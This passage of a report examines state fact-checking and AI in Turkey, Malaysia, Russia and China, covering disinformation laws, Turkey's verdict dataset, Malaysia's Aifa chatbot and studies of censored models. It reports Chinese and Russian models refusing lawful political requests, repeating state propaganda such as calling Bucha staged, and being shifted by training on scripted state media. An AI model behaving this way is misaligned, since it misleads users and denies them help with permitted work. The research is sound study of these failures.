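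The acquittal supports the Constitutional Court's view that the elements of the offence protect defendants, but Arı had already spent 29 days in prison. He said he slept on the floor for about 22 of them, in a prison where wards for 28 people held up to 80. His two spells in prison lasted 104 days in total, all before any verdict. Both fell between two December counts, so the annual census of jailed journalists would not include them.

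Arı was one of many journalists arrested in 2026. The Committee to Protect Journalists reported two more disinformation arrests in late September and four more journalists under arrest or house arrest in October. In October and November, the authorities also seized control of two independent broadcasters, Halk TV and Sözcü TV. Article 217/A is thus only one of the powers Turkey uses against critical media.

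### Who decides that a report is false

No prosecution described here openly relied on a verdict from the Centre for Countering Disinformation, and it is unproven that prosecutors use its verdicts as evidence. MLSA's report on the 39 hearings does not mention the verdicts, but this is weak evidence that they play no part, because MLSA's observers recorded charges, detention, court decisions and procedural problems, not the documents in each file. Prosecutors could also read the Centre's bulletins without citing them. Published indictments would show whether prosecutors use the verdicts as evidence.

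Most cases whose origin is known began with a complaint or a prosecutor's own judgment. Şahin complained about Arı, and the governor complained about Yum. In May 2026 the chief prosecutor's office in Aydın, in western Turkey, had the journalist Yelis Ayaz arrested over a report about a school. The same day, the office said that the reporting was untrue and that the complaints had concerned a toy gun, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Journalist Yelis Ayaz arrested in Turkey for ‘spreading disinformation’* (2026). The office itself acted as a government truth authority and did not need the Centre.

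The law makes this possible because it sets no method for deciding what is false. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation based in London, raised this objection in the case of Sinan Aygül, the first journalist jailed under the law. In December 2022 Aygül posted that a police officer and a soldier had abused a child in the town of Tatvan. A court sentenced him to ten months, but Turkey's highest criminal appeal court overturned the conviction, and he won the retrial. MLSA has since taken the case to the European Court of Human Rights, arguing that a law with no procedure for establishing falsity gives the administration and the judiciary a monopoly on information.

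The Centre could easily fill that gap. A prosecutor who needs to show that a claim is false could attach the Presidency's bulletin, and a judge might hesitate to contradict it. But the bulletin would prove nothing about the defendant's intention, and, as the prison case shows, it might be unreliable on the facts if the Centre had asked only the institution that the report criticised.

### The Centre's verdicts as AI data

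The Directorate of Communications has published about 2,810 of the Centre's records on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Each record gives a false claim from social media and the official verification, in Turkish and English. The topics include earthquakes, elections, migration and the economy. The licence lets anyone reuse the records if they give credit. The Directorate says the dataset will help developers build models that detect disinformation in Turkish, and will support research and media literacy.

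The Directorate also uses AI. Its *Digital Transformation Breakthrough* lists language models on its own servers, a chatbot for staff, automated video production and a system that monitors international media, analyses their tone and flags unusual activity. The list does not include a tool that drafts the Centre's verdicts or one that tracks journalists inside Turkey. In the Directorate's *Head of Communications Duran’s statement on our Directorate’s artificial intelligence initiatives*, its head, Burhanettin Duran, adds that AI also classifies applications to CİMER, the Presidency's channel for public requests and complaints. There is no evidence that software played any part in the arrests of Arı, Yum or Ayaz.

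The publication of the records and its purpose are documented, but the Directorate's announcements don't name any outside developers that have used them, so it is unclear whether any have. The following account of how the verdicts could spread is inference.

A developer could train a detector on the Directorate's records, which the Directorate describes as false claims with their corrections. Detectors also need examples of true statements, which the developer would have to find elsewhere, and ministry press releases would be a convenient source. The software might then learn to separate the two groups by subject and tone. A post accusing the disaster agency of withholding aid would resemble the false examples, and a post praising the agency would resemble the true ones, regardless of what had happened. A careful developer could reduce the problem by adding accurate criticism, such as the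 prison report, to the true examples.

A fact-checking tool could also match new posts to the 2,810 claims in the records. Suppose the Centre correctly rejected a rumour about aid in 2023. After the next earthquake, the tool might match a true report to that rumour because both mention blocked lorries and the same agency. The licence requires credit, but if the credit appears only in the tool's documentation, someone reading the verdict "false" would not know that it came from the Presidency.

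The dataset's 2,810 short records are less likely to influence general-purpose chatbots through training, because they are a tiny part of the text these models learn from. They could matter more when a chatbot searches for sources to answer a question. If few other pages discuss a local Turkish rumour, the search may find mostly the official correction. The chatbot's answer could then look like independent confirmation of the Centre's verdict when it only repeats it. Turkey's dataset could reach models built anywhere, whereas the governments of Russia and China shape the models that companies build at home.

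Publishing the records also has the advantage of letting outsiders inspect them. Researchers could count how many verdicts concern the government's own conduct and look for claims that later proved true. They could also compare the records with the dates and subjects of prosecutions to help test whether the Centre's verdicts lead to charges.

### Making state websites easier for AI to read

A circular signed by Duran sets technical standards for the websites of public institutions, so that AI systems can identify and prioritise state content more accurately. raport.ba's *Türkiye uses artificial intelligence to make official content more understandable* reports that the circular covers file structures and technical requirements, with examples, and that the Directorate plans to test how well institutions comply. The Directorate says that language models are changing how people find information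 and that their unverified or misleading answers may harm the public. It wants official pages to be reliable references for citizens and machines.

The reason is sound for many everyday questions. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax deadline or an evacuation zone needs the official answer, which can be hard to find on a badly built website. The Directorate also describes its AI programme as a way to protect data and reduce dependence on foreign technology, aims most governments would consider reasonable.

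The aim of having AI systems prioritise state content is harder to defend when the state is a party to the dispute. The circular cannot make a foreign company rank ministries above newspapers, but it can make ministries' pages easier to find and quote. Meanwhile, the websites of small news outlets stay as they are, and courts block some of them. Better formatting also does not supply information that an institution leaves out. A chatbot could use Esenler's website to check Saydam's report on the land sale only if the municipality had posted its confirmation there.

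## Malaysia: a regulator's AI fact-checking chatbot

Malaysia's government runs its own AI verification tool, while Turkey's publishes its verdicts as data that AI developers can choose to use. On 28 January 2025 the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), which regulates broadcasting, telecoms and the internet, launched a fact-checking chatbot called Aifa. The chatbot only answers questions, but the Commission also licenses social media platforms, asks them to remove posts and investigates people for what they write online.

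### How Aifa answers

Aifa, short for Artificial Intelligence Fact-check Assistant, is an extension of Sebenarnya.my (roughly "actually"), a portal where the Commission has published corrections of viral claims since 2017. Users reach the chatbot through the portal or WhatsApp and enter a message they doubt. Aifa uses machine learning to match the message with "trustworthy sources" and replies in Malay, English, Mandarin or Tamil, according to *Sebenarnya.my Chatbot AIFA Launched To Combat Fake News* (2025), from the state news agency Bernama. At launch it accepted only text, but the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, promised that it would later accept video and graphics.

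In *Combating scams and disinformation*, a column welcoming the tool, Muhammad Najib explains that Aifa draws its answers from government sources such as Sebenarnya.my and suggests credible sources to the user if it has no answer. Najib belongs to the DAP, a party in the governing coalition. Suggesting other sources is a sensible fallback, because a chatbot without one may invent an answer. But Aifa can lack an answer either because nobody has yet rebutted a false claim or because no ministry has admitted a true one, and the user cannot tell which.

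At the launch, the minister did not explain how close a match must be before Aifa treats a message as a known claim, or whether staff review its replies. In a statement reprinted by the reform group Aliran, the Centre for Independent Journalism, a Malaysian free-expression group, asked how the Commission would moderate the chatbot and which guidelines it would follow.

### The ministry's case

Many Malaysians get their news from forwarded WhatsApp messages, and some of these look official but are fake, as Fahmi told Malay Mail (2025) and other outlets at the launch. The media analyst Sara Chinnasamy pointed out in The Star's *Experts* (2025) that neither WhatsApp nor outside fact-checkers can examine messages in transit because they are encrypted. A chatbot avoids this problem because recipients submit the messages themselves, which leaves the encryption intact. This is an advantage over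 monitoring software.

Scams strengthen the case. Losses were 1.2 billion ringgit in 2023 and 1.5 billion in 2024, according to police figures in The Star's *MCMC AI fact-checker gets 57,000 queries since Jan launch* (2025). The Star's *QuickCheck* (2026), about scammers impersonating the Commission's own officers, notes that criminals often pose as government authorities. When a poster with the prime minister's picture offered 500 ringgit in Ramadan aid, the finance ministry knew at once that no such scheme existed, as Bernama's *Viral Ramadan Aid, e-Tunai Credit Claims Are Fake* reports. Checking the poster with the text-only version of Aifa would have been awkward, because the user would have had to retype it.

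The chatbot's support for four languages is also useful because many elderly Malaysians read only one of them. Wathshlah Naidu, who heads the Centre for Independent Journalism, welcomed the chatbot but told The Star that it lacked the ethnic languages of Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo. According to Muhammad Najib, it can handle two of these languages, Kadazan-Dusun and Iban, with some limitations. Naidu also warned that coded language and fast-changing slang could lead the chatbot to classify legitimate information as false.

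The minister's own examples of fake news were less suitable for the tool. The Star's *Chatbot to combat fake news* (2025) lists three, including a rumour that the trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, was leaving the party Umno to join PKR, the prime minister's party. In May 2025 Zafrul announced that move. The rumour may well have been false in January, since he could have changed his mind later. But a chatbot that still relied on the January denial would have wrongly called the news false in May.

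### Use, changes and tests

Aifa received 57,782 queries in its first month, about 2,140 a day, according to the Commission's deputy managing director, Zulkarnain Mohd Yasin. That was about sixteen times the monthly average for India's fact-check unit, which relies on staff. The Commission has apparently published no later figure. The service was still running in January 2026, when Bernama's *AIFA Service On WhatsApp Faces Temporary Disruption* (2026) announced two hours of maintenance. Jikur's *AIFA* (2026) reports that the Commission was still promoting it that June. In November 2026, Utusan Malaysia's *Guna AI untuk tangkis penularan maklumat palsu* (2026) carried a Bernama story that encouraged the public to use AI to check viral content, especially deepfakes. It is unclear whether Aifa can check deepfakes yet.

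Malaysiakini's *MCMC to enhance AI fact-check chatbot with new data for better accuracy* reports that the Commission has promised to add new data and sources so that Aifa's answers are accurate, to study which issues users ask about and to write user guidelines. The reason for these changes is unclear. They may be a response to wrong answers or routine maintenance of a new service.

There seems to be no independent test of Aifa's accuracy, so praise and criticism of its answers both rest on impressions. Other Malaysian government chatbots have a mixed record. MyGOV AI went offline soon after its 2025 debut because users found its answers inaccurate and nonsensical, and was still suspended almost a year later, according to the technology site SoyaCincau (2026). The site found no factual errors when it put simple questions about the current administration to PMX AI, a chatbot modelled on the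 prime minister. Government sources are strongest on such questions, so a useful test of Aifa would also include accurate criticism of the government.

### A bribery claim under three designs

In a hypothetical case, a user pastes a forwarded message into the chatbot: "The head of the district land office took 200,000 ringgit to approve the hillside flats." The only relevant document in the chatbot's reference set is a press statement in which the ministry calls the allegation baseless.

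#### Official sources only

The denial mentions the same official, office and bribe, so the software retrieves it as an excellent match. The language model, instructed to answer only from the documents supplied, outputs: "This claim is false. The ministry has confirmed that the allegation is baseless."

Radzi Razak of the journalists' group Gerakan Media Merdeka worried, in Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots risk bias, censorship, say journalists* (2025), that officials could program such a chatbot to play down certain issues or label criticism as fake news. A chatbot that faithfully follows government sources could do the same without any tampering, because a ministry can publish a denial within hours, whereas evidence against an official normally reaches the official record only when prosecutors bring a charge, which may take years or never happen. Adding more government websites makes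 the answer worse, because five departments may repeat the same statement, which will then look like five rebuttals.

The same design works for the Ramadan poster but can fail when officials are accused of wrongdoing. Suppose that 100 bribery allegations circulate and 30 are true. Ministries deny 90 per cent of the true ones and 90 per cent of the false ones, since an accused official has reason to deny both. Relying on these denials, the chatbot answers "false" 90 times and is wrong 27 times. Its precision, the share of flagged statements that really are false, is 70 per cent. But 70 per cent of the allegations were false to begin with, so the denials add no information about which ones are true.

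Now suppose that 100 rumours about cash aid circulate, and again 30 are true. The finance ministry denies 90 per cent of the false rumours and none of the true ones, so the chatbot answers "false" 63 times and is right every time. A denial is good evidence that a claim is false only if the ministry would not have denied the claim had it been true.

Wording such as "The ministry denies this" would reduce the damage, because it is accurate and users can discount it. They would still not learn whether anyone had produced evidence against the denial.

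#### Official sources plus press and court records

Suppose a newspaper has quoted two contractors who say they paid the bribe, and one of them has said so under oath in a civil suit. The software retrieves the denial, the article and the court filing. If the model must answer "true" or "false", it needs a rule for choosing between the conflicting accounts. If it counts documents, ten outlets that reprinted the ministry's statement will outweigh one investigation. If it ranks sources by authority, it may also favor the ministry's denial.

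Adding independent evidence can help. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which models judged claims much more accurately when researchers gave them summaries of articles by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. But press articles have their own biases. The Philippine news site Rappler runs a chatbot that answers from its published stories, one of the newsroom projects in GIJN's *How Newsrooms Are Using AI Chatbots to Leverage Their Own Reporting*. Such a tool would have the allegation in its sources but would repeat the newsroom's mistakes. If the contractors are lying because they lost a tender, a chatbot that had to give a verdict and answered "true" would wrong an innocent official. A government that chose the outlets could also leave out the one that broke the story.

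#### A tool that can answer "disputed"

With the same documents, the model can now give a less certain but much more informative answer: "Disputed. Two contractors say they paid, one of them under oath. The ministry denies it. No court has ruled."

Even if the software were allowed to answer "disputed", it would still answer "false" when the set held only the denial, because it would find no dispute. The designers also have to add a rule that a denial by the accused party can't settle a claim. They need a minimum standard of evidence too, such as a document or a named witness, or anyone could smear an official by inventing a rumour and getting it labelled "disputed".

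The answers would change as the case developed:

| What has happened | Official sources only | Press and court records added, answer must be "true" or "false" | Same sources, "disputed" or "unconfirmed" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry denies a rumour | "False" | "False" | "Unconfirmed", because only the ministry has commented |
| Two contractors tell a newspaper they paid | "False" | Depends on how the software ranks sources | "Disputed", with both accounts |
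| Prosecutors charge the official | "False", until someone adds the charge | Probably "true", before any trial | "Disputed", with a note that the trial is pending |
| A court convicts the official | "True", if the judgment outranks the old denial | "True" | "True", citing the judgment |

The official-only design is therefore least useful while the public is still arguing about the case and most reliable when the matter is over.

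### Allegations that officials denied

Malaysia has already had a major case of this kind. In 2015 journalists traced almost US$700 million to the bank accounts of the prime minister, Najib Razak, amid a scandal over the state investment fund 1MDB. In January 2016 the Attorney-General announced the money was a gift from the Saudi royal family and closed the matter. A month later the Commission blocked The Malaysian Insider, a news site that had reported, citing an unnamed source, that the anti-corruption agency had enough evidence for a charge. In March 2018 a deputy communications minister said any news about the fund that the government had not verified was fake.

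A chatbot built on official sources would have given the same answer until May 2018, when the government lost an election. The answer would then have changed because a new government had taken over and reopened the case. A court convicted the former prime minister in 2020 over money from a former subsidiary of the fund. In December 2025 the High Court convicted him over the main scandal and rejected the story of the Saudi gift.

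Two disputes from 2026 remain open. In February the Malaysian Bar (2026), the lawyers' professional body, responded to allegations about the head of the anti-corruption agency by asking for "principled transparency" instead of "defensive reaction". The allegations may be unfounded, but the accused person ran the agency that would normally be the official source on whether an official is corrupt.

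The other dispute involves the Commission itself. In September the American AI company Anthropic published a report. The Commission said that it had no part in the activities described there and that they lay outside its mandate (Haizan, 2026, *Laporan Anthropic*). *MCMC teliti laporan Anthropic, nafi terbabit operasi manipulasi* (Zainury, 2026) describes this as a denial of involvement in a manipulation operation. By November the government had asked Anthropic about the alleged use of its technology in an influence operation aimed at Malaysian voters, according to the Danish fact-checking site Tjekdet (2026, *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda*). The denial may be true, but if a user asks Aifa about the report, the obvious source for the answer is a statement by the Commission, which owns the chatbot and is a party to the dispute.

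Muhammad Najib expects any bias in favour of the government to go viral and attract scrutiny. That is likely if the chatbot praises a minister absurdly, but an answer that repeats a press statement looks normal, and most users would have no reason to post a screenshot of it. Official sources can also be wrong about matters other than themselves. Nadeswaran (2026) argues in *Ministry not practising own 'verify before sharing' slogan* that leaders who urge caution keep undermining the message by their own actions. A chatbot that checks claims only against official sources is poorly placed to correct those leaders.

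### Malaysia's laws against false news

The 2018 Anti-Fake News Act covered news that was "wholly or partly false" and carried up to six years in prison. Parliament passed it in April, a few weeks before the election. The first person convicted was Salah Salem Saleh Sulaiman, a Danish citizen who had posted a video accusing the police of taking 50 minutes to respond to a shooting. The police said their records showed eight minutes. Sulaiman pleaded guilty and spent a month in jail because he could not pay the fine. The police may have been right about the response time, but the law had made a complaint about slow policing a crime, based on the police's own records.

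The police also investigated Mahathir Mohamad, the opposition leader, under the Act after he claimed that someone had sabotaged his plane. He won the election days later, and his government tried to repeal the law. The Senate, where the previous ruling coalition still had a majority, blocked the first attempt in 2018, but Parliament completed the repeal in December 2019.

Fake-news offences returned in March 2021, during a state of emergency declared over the pandemic. An emergency ordinance, issued without a vote in Parliament, punished false news about Covid-19 or the emergency with up to three years in prison. It was narrower than the 2018 Act, but the emergency was politically disputed because it had suspended Parliament. The ordinance was no longer in force by the end of 2021.

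Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which has lasted much longer, makes it an offence to send online content that is, among other things, false or offensive, with intent to annoy, abuse, threaten or harass someone. In February 2018 a court convicted the artist Fahmi Reza under this section for caricaturing the then prime minister as a clown, and sentenced him to a month in jail and a fine. An appeal court later removed the jail term. In 2021 prosecutors charged Heidy Quah, a refugee-rights activist, over a Facebook post about conditions in an immigration detention centre. A court discharged her the following year because the charge was defective.

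An amendment that took effect in February 2025, two weeks after Aifa's launch, changed "offensive" to "grossly offensive", which protects some rude but harmless posts. It also raised the maximum fine tenfold to 500,000 ringgit and the maximum prison term from one year to two, and it left false content in the list. In August 2025 the Court of Appeal ruled in Quah's favour that the words "offensive" and "annoy" in the older text were unconstitutional, and the government appealed. Neither the amendment nor the ruling requires anyone independent to establish that a statement is false before an investigation starts.

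### One Commission, several jobs

In 2024 the Commission asked platforms to remove 19,546 items, and they removed 17,245, or 88 per cent. Those were more than two-thirds of the 25,114 removals the government counted from 2020 to 27 January 2025. Bernama describes the 2024 items as "fraudulent content", while The Star and Free Malaysia Today describe them as fake news. As with India's takedown figures, the published totals do not separate scams from disputed political claims.

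Platforms evidently decline or fail to act on some of these requests. But since January 2025, platforms with more than eight million users in Malaysia have needed a licence from the Commission, so a company that refuses a request is refusing its own regulator. Zulkarnain argued that the rules aim to make platforms responsible for content, not to restrict free expression, and that Britain, Australia and Germany have taken similar steps. This is a reasonable defence of licensing, but it does not address giving both licensing and fact-checking to a body that the communications minister can direct.

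The questions people send to Aifa are also sensitive. Someone who wants to check an allegation against a minister sends it, from a personal phone number, to the body that investigates offences under section 233. Wathshlah Naidu pointed out that the government is exempt from Malaysia's Personal Data Protection Act, and asked for guarantees about users' data. Studying which issues people ask about is a good way to improve the answers, and there is no evidence that the Commission has used a question to investigate anyone. But a cautious person may not ask, particularly about the subjects where a check would be most useful.

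There is also no evidence that Aifa's answers lead to removals. But they could easily become part of a process in which Sebenarnya.my publishes a ministry's denial, Aifa repeats it to thousands of users, and the Commission cites it when it asks a platform to delete the allegation or investigates the author. Low Boon Tat, the president of the National Union of Journalists, told Free Malaysia Today that fact-checking without safeguards could become a tool for censorship, and called for oversight by a body free of government influence. Separating the office that checks claims from the one that enforces the law would break the most dangerous link in this process, between the denial and its use in enforcement.

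## Russia and China: official fact-checking and national AI models

Malaysia's Commission combines fact-checking with enforcement, but Malaysian courts have ruled against the government and voters have replaced it. In Russia and China, the state controls the criminal law, the official fact-checkers and, through regulation, what the leading AI models may answer. A court can adopt a ministry's wrong verdict and a chatbot can then repeat it, while hardly anyone involved is free to contradict it.

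### Russia's law on false information about the army

Russia's parliament added Article 207.3 to the Criminal Code on 4 March 2022, eight days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. The article criminalises publicly spreading "knowingly false information" about the use of the armed forces. The maximum sentence for the basic offence was originally three years in prison and is now five. The sentence is five to ten years if the speaker used an official position or acted out of political hatred, and ten to fifteen if the statement had grave consequences.

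Russian rights monitors have counted several hundred defendants under the article. Police have also brought thousands of cases for "discrediting" the army, a lesser offence that is usually punished with a fine and does not require proof that the statement was false.

On 7 April 2022 Ilya Yashin, an opposition politician and Moscow district councillor, talked on YouTube about the killings in Bucha, a town near Kyiv. Journalists had found the bodies of civilians in its streets after Russian troops left a week earlier. Yashin presented the Russian defence ministry's claim that the scenes were a Ukrainian provocation alongside reporting by the BBC. In December a court sentenced him to eight and a half years in prison for the broadcast. Russia freed him and sent him abroad in a prisoner exchange in August 2024.

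The word "knowingly" should have protected Yashin, because it should excuse honest mistakes. Russian courts instead treat the ministry's briefings as the truth and reason that a defendant who could read them must have known that any other account was false. A speaker who looks up the official denial and finds it unconvincing is therefore worse off than one who never checked. Yashin's account was also right. A New York Times investigation found extensive evidence that Russian troops carried out the massacre, as Rosauro notes in a report for the Brazilian fact-checking agency Lupa.

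### Fact-checkers that answer to the state

The official account of Bucha also reached the public as fact-checks. The Telegram channel War on Fakes appeared soon after the invasion and gained hundreds of thousands of subscribers. It called itself objective and did not name its writers, but Russian ministries and embassies shared its posts, according to an AFP report in The Moscow Times (2023). Roman Osadchuk of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) told AFP that the channel works because readers treat fact-checking as an authoritative source. DFRLab's *How Russia employs fake fact-checking in its disinformation arsenal* (2022) describes the same tactic on television, where the state-controlled Channel One ran a programme called "AntiFake".

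In 2023 the European Union sanctioned ANO Dialog, a nonprofit with close ties to the Kremlin, and named it as the operator of the War on Fakes website. ANO Dialog also runs Lapsha Media, named after a Russian idiom for fooling people, "hanging noodles on their ears". Lapsha Media invites users to send in their own analysis of supposed fakes. Asmolov says outsiders can hardly measure how many people take part, and argues that such projects matter because they enlist citizens to watch for dissent.

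ANO Dialog and the state news agency TASS then founded an international body, the Global Fact-Checking Network (GFCN), which organisers presented at a Moscow forum in November 2024 and the foreign ministry launched in April 2025. Its abbreviation differs by one letter from that of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which certifies more than 150 independent organisations. Lapsha Media is a member of the GFCN, and according to the Lithuanian site Res Publica, one of the GFCN's managers was earlier behind War on Fakes. A reader who found the same verdict from all three might think separate checkers had agreed.

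Much of what the GFCN publishes is not fact-checking. Euronews (2025) reports that RSF analysed 39 of the network's articles and found that at least 15 mainly promoted the network itself. Stephen Hutchings, a scholar of Russian media, told Lupa that most of the rest rebuts Western claims about the Kremlin. The network can avoid ever having to confirm an accusation against Moscow by choosing which ones to examine.

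The checks are also poor. *Fact check* (2025), by the German public broadcaster DW, compared one article's figures on Romanian support for EU policy towards Ukraine with the survey the article cited, and found that the survey's figures were much higher. Another article named the Soros family as the "shadow organizer" of protests against Donald Trump. Two of the groups involved had received Soros foundation grants, but for their general work, not for the protests.

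Other GFCN articles use true facts selectively. One, on European censorship, cites France's decision to block TikTok in its territory of New Caledonia during the 2024 unrest. The criticism is fair, but TASS's July 2025 summary of the article, *EU doubles censorship under guise of countering Russian threat*, leaves out that France's highest administrative court had ruled the block unlawful that April.

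Maria Zakharova, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, defends the network as an answer to biased Western fact-checkers. Western fact-checkers also make mistakes and choose their subjects, but the difference is whether a checker may publish a finding against its own government. Angie Drobnic Holan, who directs the older network, told DW that she doubted the GFCN allowed this. She had strong reason to, because under Article 207.3 a Russian fact-checker who confirmed Yashin's account of Bucha would have risked the same sentence.

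### Announced tools and working ones

In February 2023 Russia's media regulator, Roskomnadzor, announced Oculus, software that scans images and videos for banned material such as calls to unauthorised protests. Officials said it could process more than 200,000 images a day, whereas staff had managed about a hundred. These figures come from the operator and cover only capacity, not how often Oculus flags lawful images or how many users the authorities have pursued because of it. Oculus is a monitoring tool that recognises symbols and scenes but cannot judge whether a caption is true.

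The GFCN's use of AI is even less certain. Andrey Kondrashov, the head of TASS, told a Russian-Chinese media forum in Beijing that the network uses AI to identify false information and trace its origin. Asmolov reads this as a statement of intent that shows how Russian officials want people to see the project, not as proof that such a system works. None of the articles that DW examined would have required such a system.

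Researchers have much better evidence about publicly available AI products. *Generic visuality of war?* (2025) compared Kandinsky, a Russian image generator, with the American Midjourney. Midjourney produced a picture for every prompt about the war, including those about events that never happened. Kandinsky refused every prompt about Russian attacks on Ukrainian cities, as well as some that asked for the "liberation" of those cities, the Kremlin's term. This crude filter blocks government propaganda as well as criticism, which suggests that the developers cared more about avoiding trouble than about spreading a message.

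### A true warning in Wuhan

China's government opened a national rumour-refuting website, Piyao, in August 2018. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, runs it with the state news agency Xinhua. Piyao combines more than forty local sites, takes reports from the public and publishes corrections based on information from ministries, state media and party newspapers. Its operators said at the launch that it used AI to identify rumours. Many of its corrections deal with food scares and quack cures, where an official answer is useful. Chinese criminal law also allows up to seven years in prison for inventing or knowingly spreading false reports about epidemics and disasters, and police can detain people for days for lesser rumours.

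On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, told former classmates in a private chat group that seven people from a local seafood market had SARS and were in isolation, and asked them to warn their families to be careful. On 1 January the Wuhan police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours about the outbreak, and state television repeated the announcement. Two days later the police summoned Li and had him sign a letter of reprimand accusing him of making untrue statements that seriously disturbed social order.

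Li's warning was wrong in one detail, because the patients had Covid-19, not SARS, though the two diseases are caused by closely related viruses. The warning conflicted more seriously with the official record, because the city's health commission had just reported no clear evidence that the disease passed between people. A chatbot limited to official sources would have labelled the warning false.

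The state eventually admitted the mistake. In late January a commentary on the Supreme People's Court's social media account suggested that the public might have been safer if it had believed the "rumour" and worn masks. Li, who had caught the virus at work, died on 7 February. In March national investigators called the reprimand improper, and the Wuhan police withdrew it and apologised, eleven weeks after issuing it.

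### What Chinese AI services may say

China requires the companies that build chatbots to enforce its content rules. The Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability, according to Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. A service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before launch. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, counted 611 services that had done so by November 2025.

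A technical standard from February 2024 sets numerical thresholds for these duties. Developers must reject a source of training text if more than 5 per cent of it is illegal or harmful. The finished model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a second set that it should answer. The second set covers China's political system, its history and its national heroes, so a model can't pass by refusing all political questions and has to give answers that an assessor will accept.

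The same Article 4 also requires companies to make their output more accurate. They can meet both duties on most questions, but a company that must choose between an accurate answer about a banned protest and its licence will quickly choose the licence.

China's labelling rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, concern only where content came from. Companies must put a visible or audible mark on AI-made text, images, sound and video, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden mark and warn users about content that appears to be synthetic. Many democracies want similar labels to protect people from deepfakes.

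In China the hidden mark may also expose the person who made a picture. It identifies the service that produced the file and gives the file's reference number, and Chinese services must know their users' real identities. The police could therefore ask the company to identify who made an anonymously posted satirical image. This is an inference from the rules, not a documented case.

### How the models answer

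Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases holding 100 separate conversations with each model. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked and events that had been censored on social media. Among the Chinese models, when asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No Western model refused more than 3 per cent of the time.

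Refusals at least show users that something is missing, but someone who doesn't know the subject may have no reason to doubt a false answer. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 per cent of the time, against 6 to 10 per cent for the Western models the researchers scored. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology.

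The gap shrank sharply on thirty less sensitive topics, which counts against the idea that the Chinese models were simply worse. ChatGLM, the least restrictive of the four, came out before the 2023 Measures took effect. Pan and Xu note that this does not prove that regulation caused the refusals, since ChatGLM's academic origins may explain the difference.

Most of those models date from 2023. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer ones with a neater method. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names, so that the same request concerned Beijing and Shanghai, Washington and Atlanta, or two invented towns. The table gives the share of English-language requests that each group of models refused.

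| Models | Set in China | Set abroad | Set in invented towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi) | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| Four American (two GPT models, Claude, Gemini) | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |

Kimi gave researchers a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but recommended official channels when they asked about Chinese cities. The requests were otherwise identical, so general caution cannot explain the difference.

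The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests that involved organising people. They refused 54 per cent of requests to mobilise others in support of the government, compared with 24 per cent of requests only to express support for it. This matches older research on Chinese social media, where censors often left criticism alone and removed posts that could bring people together. Yet the models also refused 42 per cent of requests to write criticism that didn't try to mobilise anyone, even though three of the four correctly classified such criticism as non-mobilising 95 per cent of the time. A government that tolerates some complaints learns from them where its officials are failing, and it loses that information when models refuse to help write them.

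Counting refusals in English understates the problem. In Chinese, 23 per cent of the political answers steered the user to official channels or buried the request in qualifications, without either refusing or helping, compared with 2 per cent in English.

Ihor Samokhodskyi, founder of the research group Policy Genome, asked six chatbots seven questions about Russian war propaganda in several languages. Alice, the assistant of the Russian technology company Yandex, refused 86 per cent of the questions in English, according to Res Publica. In Russian it refused none and repeated state propaganda in 86 per cent of its answers. Samokhodskyi writes in the Kyiv Independent that Alice told Russian speakers that Ukraine had started the war and that the Bucha massacre was staged.

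Samokhodskyi asked only seven questions, so 86 per cent means six answers, and the figures show a pattern but not a reliable rate. They also seem to conflict with *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), in which YandexGPT and its Russian competitor GigaChat refused most often in Russian. That study covered political figures, a subject on which a developer may find it safest for a model to refuse, while Samokhodskyi asked about the war, on which the state has an official account. The 2025 study also counted answers in which a model did not know the person as refusals, so some of those refusals may be harmless.

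### Four ways into a model

A state can influence a model's answers at four stages, and outsiders can see some of them better than others.

The earliest point at which a state can influence a model is its training text. A law such as Article 207.3 changes that text without the government contacting any AI company, because people who fear prison do not post. For this reason, the Latvian project described in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) filtered Russian-language web pages on sensitive topics, as well as blocking known propaganda sites. Governments can also add text. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched the Chinese part of a large open training collection for long passages that matched news the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 1.64 per cent of the documents, 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among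 documents that mentioned particular leaders and political institutions, the share reached 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a blacklist of official sites would miss most of them.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers trained a small open model further on it. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country. Commercial companies train much larger models on far more varied text, so the effect on their products may be weaker.

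The second stage is fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on chosen examples to shape how it answers. The nationality of the users a model is adapted for is a poor guide to its answers. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested four open models built on the same base, some adapted for Ukrainian users and one for Russian users, on ten disputed claims about the war. When the questions were in Russian, a model adapted for Ukrainians resisted Russian disinformation least, and the model adapted for Russians rejected it most firmly.

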